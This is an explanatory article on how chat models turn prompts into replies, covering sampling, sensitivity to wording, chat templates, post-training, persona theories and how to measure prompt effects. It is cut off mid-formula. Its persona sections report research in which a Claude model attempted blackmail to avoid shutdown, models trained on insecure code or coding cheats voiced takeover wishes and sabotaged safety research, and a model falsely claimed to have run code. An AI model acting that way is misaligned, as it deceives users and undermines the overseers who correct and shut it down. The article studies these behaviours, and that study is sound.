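# How chat models respond to unfamiliar inputs and to the wording of instructions

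## How a chat model turns a prompt into a reply

A chat model is a large language model (a neural network that predicts text) that its developer has trained further to hold conversations. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The prompt is all the text the model receives before it replies, including the user's latest message, the earlier turns of the conversation and, usually, hidden instructions from the company that deploys the model. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning sometimes changes the reply. A prompt unlike anything in the training text can also lead to strange errors.

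*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a user of the social network Mastodon asked four assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash to be washed. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to seven models with public weights, wording each question six ways. One question was about filling the tank at a gas station 50 metres from home. Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, favoured driving on two of the six wordings and walking on the other four. Random sampling did not cause this difference, because Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly from the network.

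Someone who used one of the two wordings that worked would conclude that Qwen3-8B can handle errands that need a car, while someone who used any of the others would conclude that it can't. Judging which conclusion is right, and whether the result was due to the prompt or the model, takes some knowledge of how the model processes a prompt and produces a reply.

### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

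A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network reads the sequence and gives every token in the vocabulary a score for how well it would fit next. A standard formula, the softmax, turns those scores into probabilities. In an example from Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear*, "mat" would get a high probability after "The cat sat on the". The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply.

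Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply and $\theta$ for the network's parameters, the numbers that training has set. The probability of the whole reply is then

$$P_\theta(y_1,\dots,y_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

This is the usual factorisation of text into next-token predictions, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives for any sequence. Here each prediction is also conditioned on the prompt $x$, so changing a comma in the prompt can in principle alter all of them, though most such changes alter them very little.

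The tokens already written affect the next token in the same way. Suppose "Drive" has probability 0.4 as the first token, "there" has probability 0.9 after "Drive", and the full stop has probability 0.95 after "Drive there". The reply "Drive there." then has probability 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.34, and nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word. When a reply opens with its verdict, the rest tends to follow from it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes a reply that recommends walking in its first sentence and then gives numbered reasons why driving such a short distance is inefficient.

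Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the answer depends on that reasoning as well as on the prompt. In the Qwen3-8B test, Li and colleagues bypassed this step by appending "Final:" directly after the prompt and comparing the probabilities the model then gave to "WALK" and "DRIVE". Their scores therefore measure which answer the model favors before it has written anything. A user who let the same model reason first might get a different answer.

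How the software picks the token is a separate setting. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable one, and the same prompt then gives the same reply (small numerical differences between computers aside). Under sampling it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, after dividing every score by a number called the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}.$$

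Here $s_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $\tau$ is the temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the network's probabilities are unchanged. A lower temperature increases the most likely token's lead over the others, and a higher one reduces it. As $\tau$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. People who use a chat website generally leave this setting to the provider. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* tested ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet on moral dilemmas through their chat websites, so all its results reflect the providers' default settings.

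### A small push that reverses an answer

Suppose there are only two candidate answers, "Walk" with a score of 2.0 and "Drive" with a score of 1.6. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, "Walk" has probability 7.39 / 12.34, or about 60%, and "Drive" has about 40%. If rewording the question raises the score of "Drive" by 0.8, to 2.4, the two probabilities swap and "Drive" becomes the more likely answer, even though the model's parameters have not changed.

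Only the gap between the scores matters here. It went from 0.4 in favour of walking to 0.4 in favour of driving, and adding the same amount to both scores would have changed nothing. (Lambert makes the same point about the scores used to rank replies in training, which obey the same formula.)

The apparent effect of a rewording depends heavily on the decoding method. Greedy decoding gives "Walk" every time before the rewording and "Drive" every time after it, which looks like a complete reversal. Sampling at temperature 1 gives "Walk" in 60 runs out of 100 before the rewording and 40 after it. At temperature 0.7, a common setting and the one Li and colleagues used for most of the models they sampled, the counts are 64 and 36.

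In this example, a single pair of replies is almost useless for comparing the two wordings. Two runs of the same prompt at temperature 1 differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while one run of each wording differs 52% of the time. Attributing a difference to the wording therefore requires knowing the noise floor, which is the variation between repeated runs of one unchanged prompt.

The gap varies widely in real models. Li and colleagues report the same gap as in this example, the log probability of "WALK" minus the log probability of "DRIVE". On the car-wash question it averaged +2.2 for Qwen3.5-27B, which is odds of about 9 to 1 for walking, and +13.8 for Qwen3-4B, which is about a million to one. A shift of 0.8 would not reverse either preference. Qwen3-8B was closer to even on the gas-station question, where its score averaged +1.5 at 10 metres and had dropped below zero by 50 metres,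 the distance in the original question.

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answer even when the model strongly favours one answer on average. Qwen3-4B leaned strongly towards walking to the gas station, and its average switched to driving only at 3 kilometres. Yet one of the six wordings made it favour driving at 50 metres, so some wordings must shift its preference by far more than 0.8. Changes that are irrelevant to the question can also affect the answer. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found the answers highly sensitive to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

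The picture of considerations adding to a score is a simplification, but it has some experimental support. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking is fine. In all seven models, the car-wash curve had much the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but was shifted towards driving by a roughly constant 2.0 to 10.1 units, as if the need for the car were one more term in a sum. If the models had treated that need as decisive, they would have preferred driving at every distance and the car-wash curve would have been flat.

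That makes even a correct answer hard to interpret. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the only one of the seven to favour driving to the car wash, and it did so on all six wordings. But it had only a weak preference for walking to a coffee shop 10 metres away (+0.9), so an ordinary-sized shift was enough to make it favour driving.

The probability of a reply depends on both the prompt $x$ and the model's parameters $\theta$, so we can't attribute a single reply to just one of them. But if only one of them changes, we can attribute a difference between replies to that change. On the same six car-wash wordings, six models favoured walking every time and GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving every time, so that difference comes from the models. The split within Qwen3-8B on the gas station comes from the wording, since the model was the same.

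### The single text behind a conversation

A chat window shows separate messages, but the network receives one continuous sequence of tokens. A piece of code called the chat template builds this sequence and wraps each message in special tokens, or role markers, that show where the message starts and ends and who it is from. In Lambert's example, the sequence starts with a system prompt (instructions that a deploying company usually places before the conversation) telling the model to be a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. The user's turn follows, asking how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The text ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there until it generates the marker that closes the turn.

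In Lambert's example the reply is "Oh just 6." When the user asks whether the model is sure, the template joins the whole conversation again, so the new prompt includes that reply. The model's earlier words influence its next ones just as the user's words do. Understanding AI uses this to explain how long conversations go wrong, since one reply that wrongly agrees with the user makes another more likely.

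Different model families use different markers for the same roles. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) changed only the role label on a passage, keeping the text byte-for-byte identical, and found that the label affected whether models explicitly flagged an error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes role markers as structural delimiters without meaning of their own, which may be right about how developers intend them but understates their effect.

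The hidden part of the prompt alone can determine the answer. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* began with the observation that an interview-coaching product answered "drive" to the car-wash question, while every standalone model the researchers tried answered "walk". A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same question with a structured-reasoning instruction called STAR. With STAR alone, the model answered "drive" in 20 of 20 runs, and then in 100 of 100. With the same instruction embedded in two longer, production-style prompts, it answered "drive" in 6 of 20 runs for one and in none for the other. A user who saw only the chat window could not have told these set-ups apart, and would probably have attributed the difference to the model.

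### Base models and what post-training adds

The first phase of training, pre-training, teaches the network to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents. This task is demanding. For example, continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires the method of long multiplication, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues documents rather than answering questions. Given only "What's the capital of France?", it may well produce "What's the capital of Germany? What's the capital of Italy?", since lists of such questions are common on the web. With "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it, the same base model will usually give the right answer, but it may then go on to write the user's next question.

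A chat model given only the question replies that the capital is Paris. Lambert illustrates the difference between base and chat models with Llama 3.1 405B Base and Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the Llama model further. Asked to continue "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model names George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

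This further training is called post-training, and Lambert describes three main methods. The first is instruction fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on example dialogues, still by next-token prediction. The developer usually counts only errors on the assistant's tokens, so that the model learns to write replies rather than user messages. This teaches the model the question-and-answer format and basic instruction following.

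Preference fine-tuning then works on whole replies. In its classic form, people compare pairs of replies, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict which one they will prefer, and reinforcement learning makes the chat model more likely to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert credits this stage mostly with style, including warmth, length and layout. The newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, gives credit for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics, and has done much to produce models that reason at length before they answer. Throughout these stages, the developer shapes what one character, the Assistant, says by changing $\theta$, while the product formula stays the same.

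Researchers disagree about how deep the change goes. The 2023 LIMA paper proposed that nearly all of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, and that later training mostly selects a format for talking to users. Lambert thinks this is wrong for current models. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems alone can teach a base model to write long chains of reasoning and do better on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as a change of format. The computation used for post-training has also grown. It accounted for about 5% of the total for DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, and Lambert reports rapid growth since.

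The boundary with pre-training is also not sharp. The *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a Japanese model whose pre-training data included questions and answers, marked with the separator token later used for chat. A base model trained this way may answer a bare question quite well.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input is one unlike the text the model was trained on. The model assigns probabilities to continuations of any sequence of tokens, so it has no built-in error message for unfamiliar ones. Unless training has made a reply like "I can't read this" likely, the model will produce some other reply, often a fluent one.

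The clearest examples of unfamiliar input are unreadable strings, such as random characters, text garbled by a faulty file conversion, or fragments of code run together. Modern tokenizers can split nearly all such strings into tokens from their vocabulary, so the network receives a valid sequence that resembles almost nothing in its training data.

A second kind is readable and differs only slightly from something common. The car-wash question is one example, since the answer to most questions about walking or driving a short distance is "walk". Another is a variant of psychology's false-belief task, in which a character who cannot see into a container is wrong about its contents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that models can fail when the container becomes transparent, which lets the character see what is inside. These inputs are easy to miss because they don't look strange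 to the person typing them.

A prompt can also describe an unprecedented situation in ordinary sentences. Understanding AI describes a test in which Anthropic gave a Claude model access to a fictional company's email. The emails revealed that an executive who was having an affair would shut the model down at 5 pm that day, and in some runs the model attempted blackmail. There was no real record of an AI system in that position for the model to learn from, but there is plenty of fiction about machines that resist being switched off, so the situation may have been quite familiar as a story. When asked, Claude Opus identified the set-up as an evaluation 65% of the time.

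Deciding which of these kinds a prompt belongs to takes some guesswork, since few people outside a developer can search its training data. The answer can also change with newer models. Li and colleagues caution that the car-wash question spread so widely in February 2026 that later models may have been trained on it, and may get it right for that reason.

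## Rival explanations of a reply and what each predicts

Suppose a user gives a chat model a long report and asks for a short summary that includes every figure. The user wants about 100 words, but the model returns 600. At least five explanations fit that reply, and they predict different results when the user changes the prompt and tries again.

The model may have continued the kind of text it received. Long formal prose is usually followed by more of it, so a long report makes a long summary likely. On this explanation, the model treats an instruction like any other text, and the instruction's effect depends on what usually follows similar text in the training data. Rewording the instruction in the same register should change little, but rewriting the whole prompt as a hurried text message should shorten the reply. Swapping "short" for "long" may do less than the user expects, since the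 rest of the prompt stays the same. An unreadable string should lead to more of the same, or to a document where such a string might occur, like a computer program.

Another possible explanation is that the model writes as a character that the prompt helps to select, perhaps a conscientious consultant. New wording would then matter if it suggested a different character. If the user reversed the instruction, an obliging character would comply, but a stubborn one wouldn't. Given an unreadable string, a helpful character would ask what it was.

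The user's instructions were also ambiguous, because two demands conflicted and the user didn't say which came first. The model may have inferred that the user cared more about the figures than about brevity. If so, rewording the instructions without changing their meaning should not change the reply, and reversing their meaning should reverse it. Adding "if you can't do both, keep it short" should produce a short reply.

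The reply could instead come from a disposition that holds across wordings. For example, preference training can leave a model with a habit of writing long replies, and the summary would then be about 600 words however the user phrased the request or ranked the demands. Such a disposition can be a simple habit rather than a goal, although a goal of the model's own, such as avoiding shutdown, would also hold across wordings.

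Finally, the model may have failed to process the input. For example, an instruction in the middle of a garbled table may have no effect on the reply. Reversing that instruction won't change the reply either, so this failure is easy to mistake for a disposition that instructions don't change. Paraphrasing helps to distinguish the two, because a disposition should persist under every rewording, while a failed reading usually disappears under some of them.

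| Explanation | Same meaning, new wording | Opposite instruction | Unreadable input | Clear order of priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues the text | Changes if the wording suggests another kind of document | Changes little if the rest of the prompt stays the same | More of the same, or a document where the string might occur | Little effect |
| Plays a character | Changes if the wording suggests another character | Depends on the character; an obliging one complies | Asks what the string is, unless the character breaks down | Depends on the character; an obliging one complies |
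| Follows its best guess at the user's wishes | No change | Reverses | Asks, or guesses at a likely request | Moves strongly towards the stated priority |
| Acts on a stable disposition | No change | No change | No clear prediction, though a habit may still show | No change |
| Failed to process the input | Changes erratically; a cleaner layout often helps | No change, or an erratic one | Fluent but unrelated, and different from run to run | Little effect, unless it also makes the input readable |

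"No change" means no change beyond the noise floor. More than one row can be true at once, and the character and best-guess rows are especially hard to separate because a helpful character would also guess what the user wants. One test is to keep the request fixed and tell the model that it is a telegraph clerk who charges by the word. A 60-word summary would suggest that the character matters, though a model guessing what the user wants might also take the clerk role as a hint to be brief.

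### Simulators, mirrors and role play

The pseudonymous writer janus set out the character explanation shortly before ChatGPT appeared, in *Simulators*, an essay that the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022. Janus calls a network trained to predict text a simulator, and calls the people and things that appear in its output simulacra. The essay compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern both a falling rock and a person with plans but have no goals of their own. The prompt supplies the starting conditions.

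From this, Janus derives the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained only to predict can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to its own. Output that portrays a scheming agent is therefore weak evidence that the network itself is scheming. Part of the argument is that GPT models never write their own prompts during training, so training doesn't reward them for steering what comes next. That premise is less secure for current chat models, because reinforcement learning scores text that the model itself produces.

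Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, noticed that three published interviews with language models had led to wildly different conclusions about their intelligence, and suggested that each model was reflecting its interviewer. *Survey of Consciousness Theory from Computational Perspective* (2023) calls this the mirror hypothesis. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbot ChatGPT Mirrors Its Users to Appear Intelligent*, a report on his February 2023 paper, gives his best-known example. He asked GPT-3 for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and it answered 18 hours and 33 minutes. When the prompt began with an instruction to answer "nonsense" to nonsensical questions, it did so.

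This example supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Sejnowski was equally intelligent both times, but the second prompt made "nonsense" an acceptable answer. The best-guess explanation accounts for the effect of that change at least as well as mirroring does. A proper test would ask the same question in the styles of different users, and experiments on how far models copy a user's style come close to this.

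Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a dialogue system resembles an improvising performer more than an actor with a script. The system starts with a range of possible characters that fit the text so far, and the conversation narrows that range. They propose a test using the game of 20 questions. A user asks the model to think of an object, asks some yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks for the answer. The user then regenerates that last reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, which it couldn't do if it had settled on one at the start.

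Shanahan and colleagues point out that a hidden note naming the object would remove the effect. Models that reason before answering can write such notes. The paper also focuses on base models. It says that with these models it is "role-play all the way down", and denies that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to break its rules) ever exposes an authentic voice underneath.

### Characters as a mixture

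A formula makes the idea of selection by context more concrete. It is an illustration, and none of these authors gives it. Let $c$ stand for a character, $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the reply. Then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_c P(c \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, c), \qquad P(c \mid x) \propto P(c)\,P(x \mid c).$$

The first part averages the replies of all the characters, weighting each character by how well it fits the prompt. In the second part, a character gains weight when text like the prompt is more common around that character than around others.

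Suppose an unusual character has a prior weight of 2%, or odds of 2 to 98. If the prompt is 50 times likelier under this character than under the rest, the odds become 100 to 98 and the weight rises to about 51%. If the unusual character makes a threat in 90% of its replies and the others in 1%, the prompt raises the overall chance of a threat from about 3% to about 46%. A user who saw only the second figure might well conclude that the model was threatening by nature.

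### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that this picture still holds after post-training. Under their persona selection model, pre-training teaches the network a distribution over personas, drawn from the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its training text. That distribution includes many hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Post-training examples act as evidence about these hypotheses. When training rewards reply $y$ to prompt $x$, the hypotheses that predicted $y$ gain weight and their competitors lose it. The result is still a distribution, so the version of the Assistant that replies also depends on chance and the current prompt. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting a reply by asking what the Assistant would do.

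They don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, or that the network always stays in character or plays the part well. They also allow that post-training adds abilities. For example, no persona from pre-training knows Anthropic's syntax for operating software tools, and they describe training on this syntax as teaching the network that the Assistant knows it.

The first evidence for the persona account is that narrow training can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to simple programming requests, and the models then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world. On the persona account, someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is more likely than most people to be malicious, so the training made the models more likely to act as malicious characters. The researchers trained another model to use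 archaic bird names, and it answered unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying that the United States had 38 states. Training on descriptions can have the same effect as training on examples. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, though this training had included no examples of it doing so.

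One critic objected in the online discussion of the post that the theory could equally have explained a model that stayed harmless after training on insecure code, since most such code comes from well-meaning people who know little about security. One of the authors replied that the training examples don't look like ordinary carelessness, and estimated that about a sixth of them add an unrequested command that gives every user full access to a file. The author also said that the model should be compared with itself before the training, and that malicious replies became more common but remained rare.

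The comparison with the original model seems a good answer to the point about base rates, and the critic conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. But the critic also said that surprising predictions made in advance would be worth much more than explanations of known results. The reply doesn't answer that complaint, because the author named the insecure-code result as one of the things that had led to the persona view.

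The behavioural evidence consists of replies that fit a human character better than a machine. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". OpenAI's o3 has claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions got worse when it did, so a developer would be unlikely to reward that behaviour.

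Marks and colleagues also wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, using words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with a goal of making paperclips, a stock motive in stories about AI takeover. This is good evidence about where the model's idea of a sinister AI comes from, but it does little to show that Claude has such a goal, because the researchers' words already implied a secret goal and the model only had to fill in what it was.

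### Requesting the bad behaviour in training

If a training example teaches the network what kind of character would write the reply, changing the prompt in that example should change what the network learns. Inoculation prompting relies on this. In the insecure-code experiment, researchers kept the bad code in the training data but rewrote the user's request to ask explicitly for insecure code. The resulting model was not broadly misaligned, unlike the one trained with the original requests. Marks and colleagues describe a similar finding at Anthropic. Teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but asking for the cheating in the training prompts prevented this. They compare this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

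These results count against any theory in which training only makes the rewarded words more likely, since the replies were essentially the same in both versions. They don't quite establish that characters are involved, because a model could learn the rule "write insecure code when someone asks for it", which would also leave its other behaviour unchanged. The persona account better explains why training on the version without the request changes behaviour so far beyond code.

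### Measuring distance from the Assistant

The theory also predicts that the network internally represents the Assistant in the same terms as other characters. Several groups have found signs of this in activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controlled the misbehaviour caused by narrow training. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Marks and colleagues caution that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would bias this evidence towards inherited features.

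*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed map. It covers three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, producing 1,200 replies per role. The researchers discarded replies that didn't express the role and averaged the activations over the rest.

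In all three models, the direction along which these averages varied most had bards, tricksters or ghosts at one end and reviewers, analysts or consultants at the other. The default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale from 0 to 1 set by the most extreme roles. On each of the next nine directions, it was at least 0.27 from either edge. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average for default replies minus the average for the roles, which gives nearly the same direction as the first.

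The researchers then changed the activations directly, which is better evidence than a map alone. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When they pushed its activations away from the Assistant end, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Prompts that cast the models as harmful characters had produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of questions without such a prompt. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant end significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to those prompts.

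Lu and colleagues tested whether ordinary conversation moves a model along the axis by having other AI models play the user for up to 15 turns, in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The target models stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Technical questions, practical how-tos, editing and requests for well-defined tasks kept the models in their default character. Emotional disclosure, demands that the model describe its own experience or reflect on its own workings, and requests for a particular authorial voice moved them away from it.

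The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. This doesn't fit the mixture formula well. In that formula, each new message multiplies the odds built up so far, so a message should predict the movement better than the position. Perhaps context doesn't accumulate the way the formula assumes. Or the axis may partly reflect a reply's topic, since a reply about grief and a reply about software will differ in their average activations whoever is speaking.

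Harmful answers were more likely on the next turn when the model was far from the Assistant end, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. The kind of character also mattered, since the demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role even though both were about equally far away. When the researchers stopped activations from falling below a typical Assistant value, harmful answers to the role-based prompts fell by nearly 60% with no loss on tests of ability.

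The axis seems to exist before post-training. The researchers took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and applied it to the matching base models. When pushed towards the Assistant end, the base models more often completed "My job is to" with a supportive profession such as therapist or consultant. All these results come from mid-sized models with no reasoning step and from simulated users, so the effect sizes may differ in current products.

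### Mistakes no character would make

Some errors don't look like ones any human-like character would make. Chat models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and they can give bizarre answers to altered riddles. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the sum in its reasoning, began its answer with "No", then apologised and said the sum was right.

Marks and colleagues compare such cases to a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Neither would be evidence against the persona model. Only a line with some other purpose, such as passing a coded message to readers, would count against it. They guess that in the Haiku case the network was combining two conflicting ideas of the Assistant, one who says no to apparent trick questions and one who knows arithmetic. They likewise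 treat strings that attackers optimise to defeat a model's training as exploiting faults in the network.

This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute. If every reply that suits no character counts as bad acting, no reply can show that the network has stopped acting. The defence needs independent evidence that the network lacked the relevant ability, for instance that it fails the same problem in every role and however the problem is worded.

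In other cases the authors agree that the reply no longer comes from the character. Some assistants, when asked to repeat a single word many times, eventually produced text resembling their pre-training data. When the whole user message was a programmer's placeholder, the word "prompt" in curly brackets, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with many lines of code, apparently continuing a script that would contain such a placeholder. Both kinds of reply came from models with extensive post-training, and both match the first row of the table.

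### What else might be choosing the reply

The authors are confident that personas explain much of what assistants do, but unsure whether they explain all of it. They describe a spectrum of views. At one end, the network is a "shoggoth", named after a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, which has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own. In between, post-training might create a router, a simple mechanism that chooses among personas.

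A router, meaning a mechanism that selects which character the network plays, could deceive people even if none of the characters is deceptive. Suppose the network can play Alice, who knows events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. A developer trains it to answer well but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play a lying Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob's denial would be true, but the system as a whole would still be hiding information it has. Both solutions would look like a stable disposition from outside.

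One of their experiments counts against the purest operating-system view. They wrote a user's message in which a coin toss decides between a dice problem, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and a script for a mass poisoning, which it tends to avoid. They stopped just before the result and had the model continue the user's sentence. It wrote "heads", the side that selected the dice problem, 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across many variants, while the base model typically gave each side about 50%. So the Assistant's preferences affected text that wasn't in the Assistant's voice. Proponents of the shoggoth view can take this to mean that the network has preferences of its own, and proponents of the operating-system view can answer that the Assistant's traits affect everything the network writes.

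Another observation, however, is evidence against the network having goals of its own. When a request for a poem about cats was entered without chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the text as a fragment of a data file. A network with its own goals would presumably pursue them outside chats as well, and the paper reports little sign of that.

Proponents of the persona explanation also have a general reason to expect it to account for much of a chat model's behaviour. A network that can already imitate thousands of goal-directed people doesn't need to develop a new kind of agency to act as a helpful one. But reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour without human examples, as it did in programs that learned chess and Go. The proponents say that their explanation didn't seem to get worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but that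 it could still become much less useful.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that developers can select for traits like helpfulness fairly easily. But it calls persona theory incomplete for both present and future systems, and says that relying on it to keep a superintelligence safe is risky. In the discussion of the original post, another commenter expected heavy reinforcement learning to gradually distort the Assistant until it no longer resembled any persona in the training text, even though it descended from a human-like one. One of the authors replied that power-seeking or gaming a test could come from a persona or from something else in the network, and that current evidence doesn't distinguish the two well.

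## Measuring how much rewording changes the answer

Most of the rival explanations predict what happens when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. A single pair of replies can't test those predictions, because of the noise floor. Take the user who wanted a short summary containing every figure and got 600 words. Suppose a tester counts any reply of 150 words or fewer as a success and wants to know how much the success rate depends on the phrasing of the request.

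### A procedure for comparing wordings

The tester first writes down what has to stay fixed: a short summary, every figure included, and no stated order of priority. The tester then writes perhaps ten versions of the request. Some are paraphrases, such as "Summarise this briefly, keeping all the figures". Others change only the layout, for example by putting the request below the report instead of above it. Keeping the two groups separate shows which kind of change affects the answer. Every run uses the same model version, system prompt and temperature, and starts a new conversation.

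Someone who hasn't seen the replies should then check that all the versions ask for the same thing. "Keeping the key figures" would fail, because it lets the model leave some out. Skipping this check tends to make a model look more sensitive to wording than it is. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, checked a public collection of human-written prompt templates by hand and removed several kinds of faulty ones. One template turned a sentence-completion task into topic classification. Another asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and accepted only the answer "other location", which no model could guess without seeing the list of categories.

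Automatic checks can miss rewordings that change a question's meaning. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) reworded medical exam questions by replacing each medical term with the candidate synonym that had the most similar embedding (a list of numbers that represents a word's use). In one of the paper's examples, "fever" correctly becomes "pyrexia". In the other, "auscultation", which means listening to the body, becomes "stethoscope". These two words occur in similar texts but have different meanings, so a changed answer to that question would be weak evidence of prompt sensitivity.

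The scoring rule also has to accept a correct answer in any form. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B ten bare prompts for deciding whether a film review was positive or negative. Average accuracy was 4% when a program searched the model's text for one of the two labels, and 69% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two labels. The model had often carried on describing the film without using either label, which the first method counted as an error.

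Finally, the tester runs every version many times and reports the average success rate together with the spread between versions.

### Separating the wording from chance

Suppose the tester runs five wordings 50 times each and gets success rates of 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which average 30%. Some of the spread around that average comes from the noise floor, because even a single wording would give a slightly different rate in each batch of 50 runs.

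Write $W$ for the number of wordings, $R$ for the runs of each, $\hat p_w$ for the success rate of wording $w$ and $\bar p$ for the average rate. The variance of the observed rates is

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{W-1}\sum_{w=1}^{W}(\hat p_w-\bar p)^2 .$$

The deviations from the average are −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 0.10, and dividing by 4 gives 0.025. To estimate the variance due to wording, the tester subtracts the part that chance would produce:

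$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{wording}} = s^2-\frac{1}{W}\sum_{w=1}^{W}\frac{\hat p_w(1-\hat p_w)}{R-1}.$$

The five values of $\hat p_w(1-\hat p_w)$ are 0.09, 0.16, 0.21, 0.24 and 0.25, which average 0.19. Dividing by 49 gives about 0.004. That leaves 0.021, and its square root is 0.145, so the standard deviation due to wording is about 14.5 percentage points. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, the test has found no effect of wording.)

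With only ten runs of each wording, chance would contribute about 0.019, nearly as much as the wording itself. With one run of each, chance in sampling would account for about nine tenths of the variation between replies in this example.

Chance also affects the gap between the best and worst wording, a commonly reported statistic. If all five wordings had a true success rate of 30%, 50 runs of each would still produce an average gap of roughly 15 points. With 30 such wordings, the average gap would be about 26 points, because more wordings give more chances for an extreme result. The best score may also be partly luck, so the winning wording should be tested on a fresh set of runs before anyone adopts it.

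Extra runs also can't make up for testing only a few wordings. Fifty runs give a fairly good estimate of the rate for each of the five phrasings, but five is a small sample of the ways to ask for a summary.

### Measures for a single question

Averages over a whole test can hide changes in individual answers. Errica and colleagues proposed two measures, called sensitivity and consistency, for tasks in which the model chooses from a fixed set of labels. Sensitivity describes how much the predicted label for one input varies across rewordings. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the share of wordings under which the model gives input $x$ the label $y$, and let $C$ be the number of possible labels. Sensitivity is then the entropy of those shares, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

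$$S(x)=-\frac{1}{\ln C}\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x).$$

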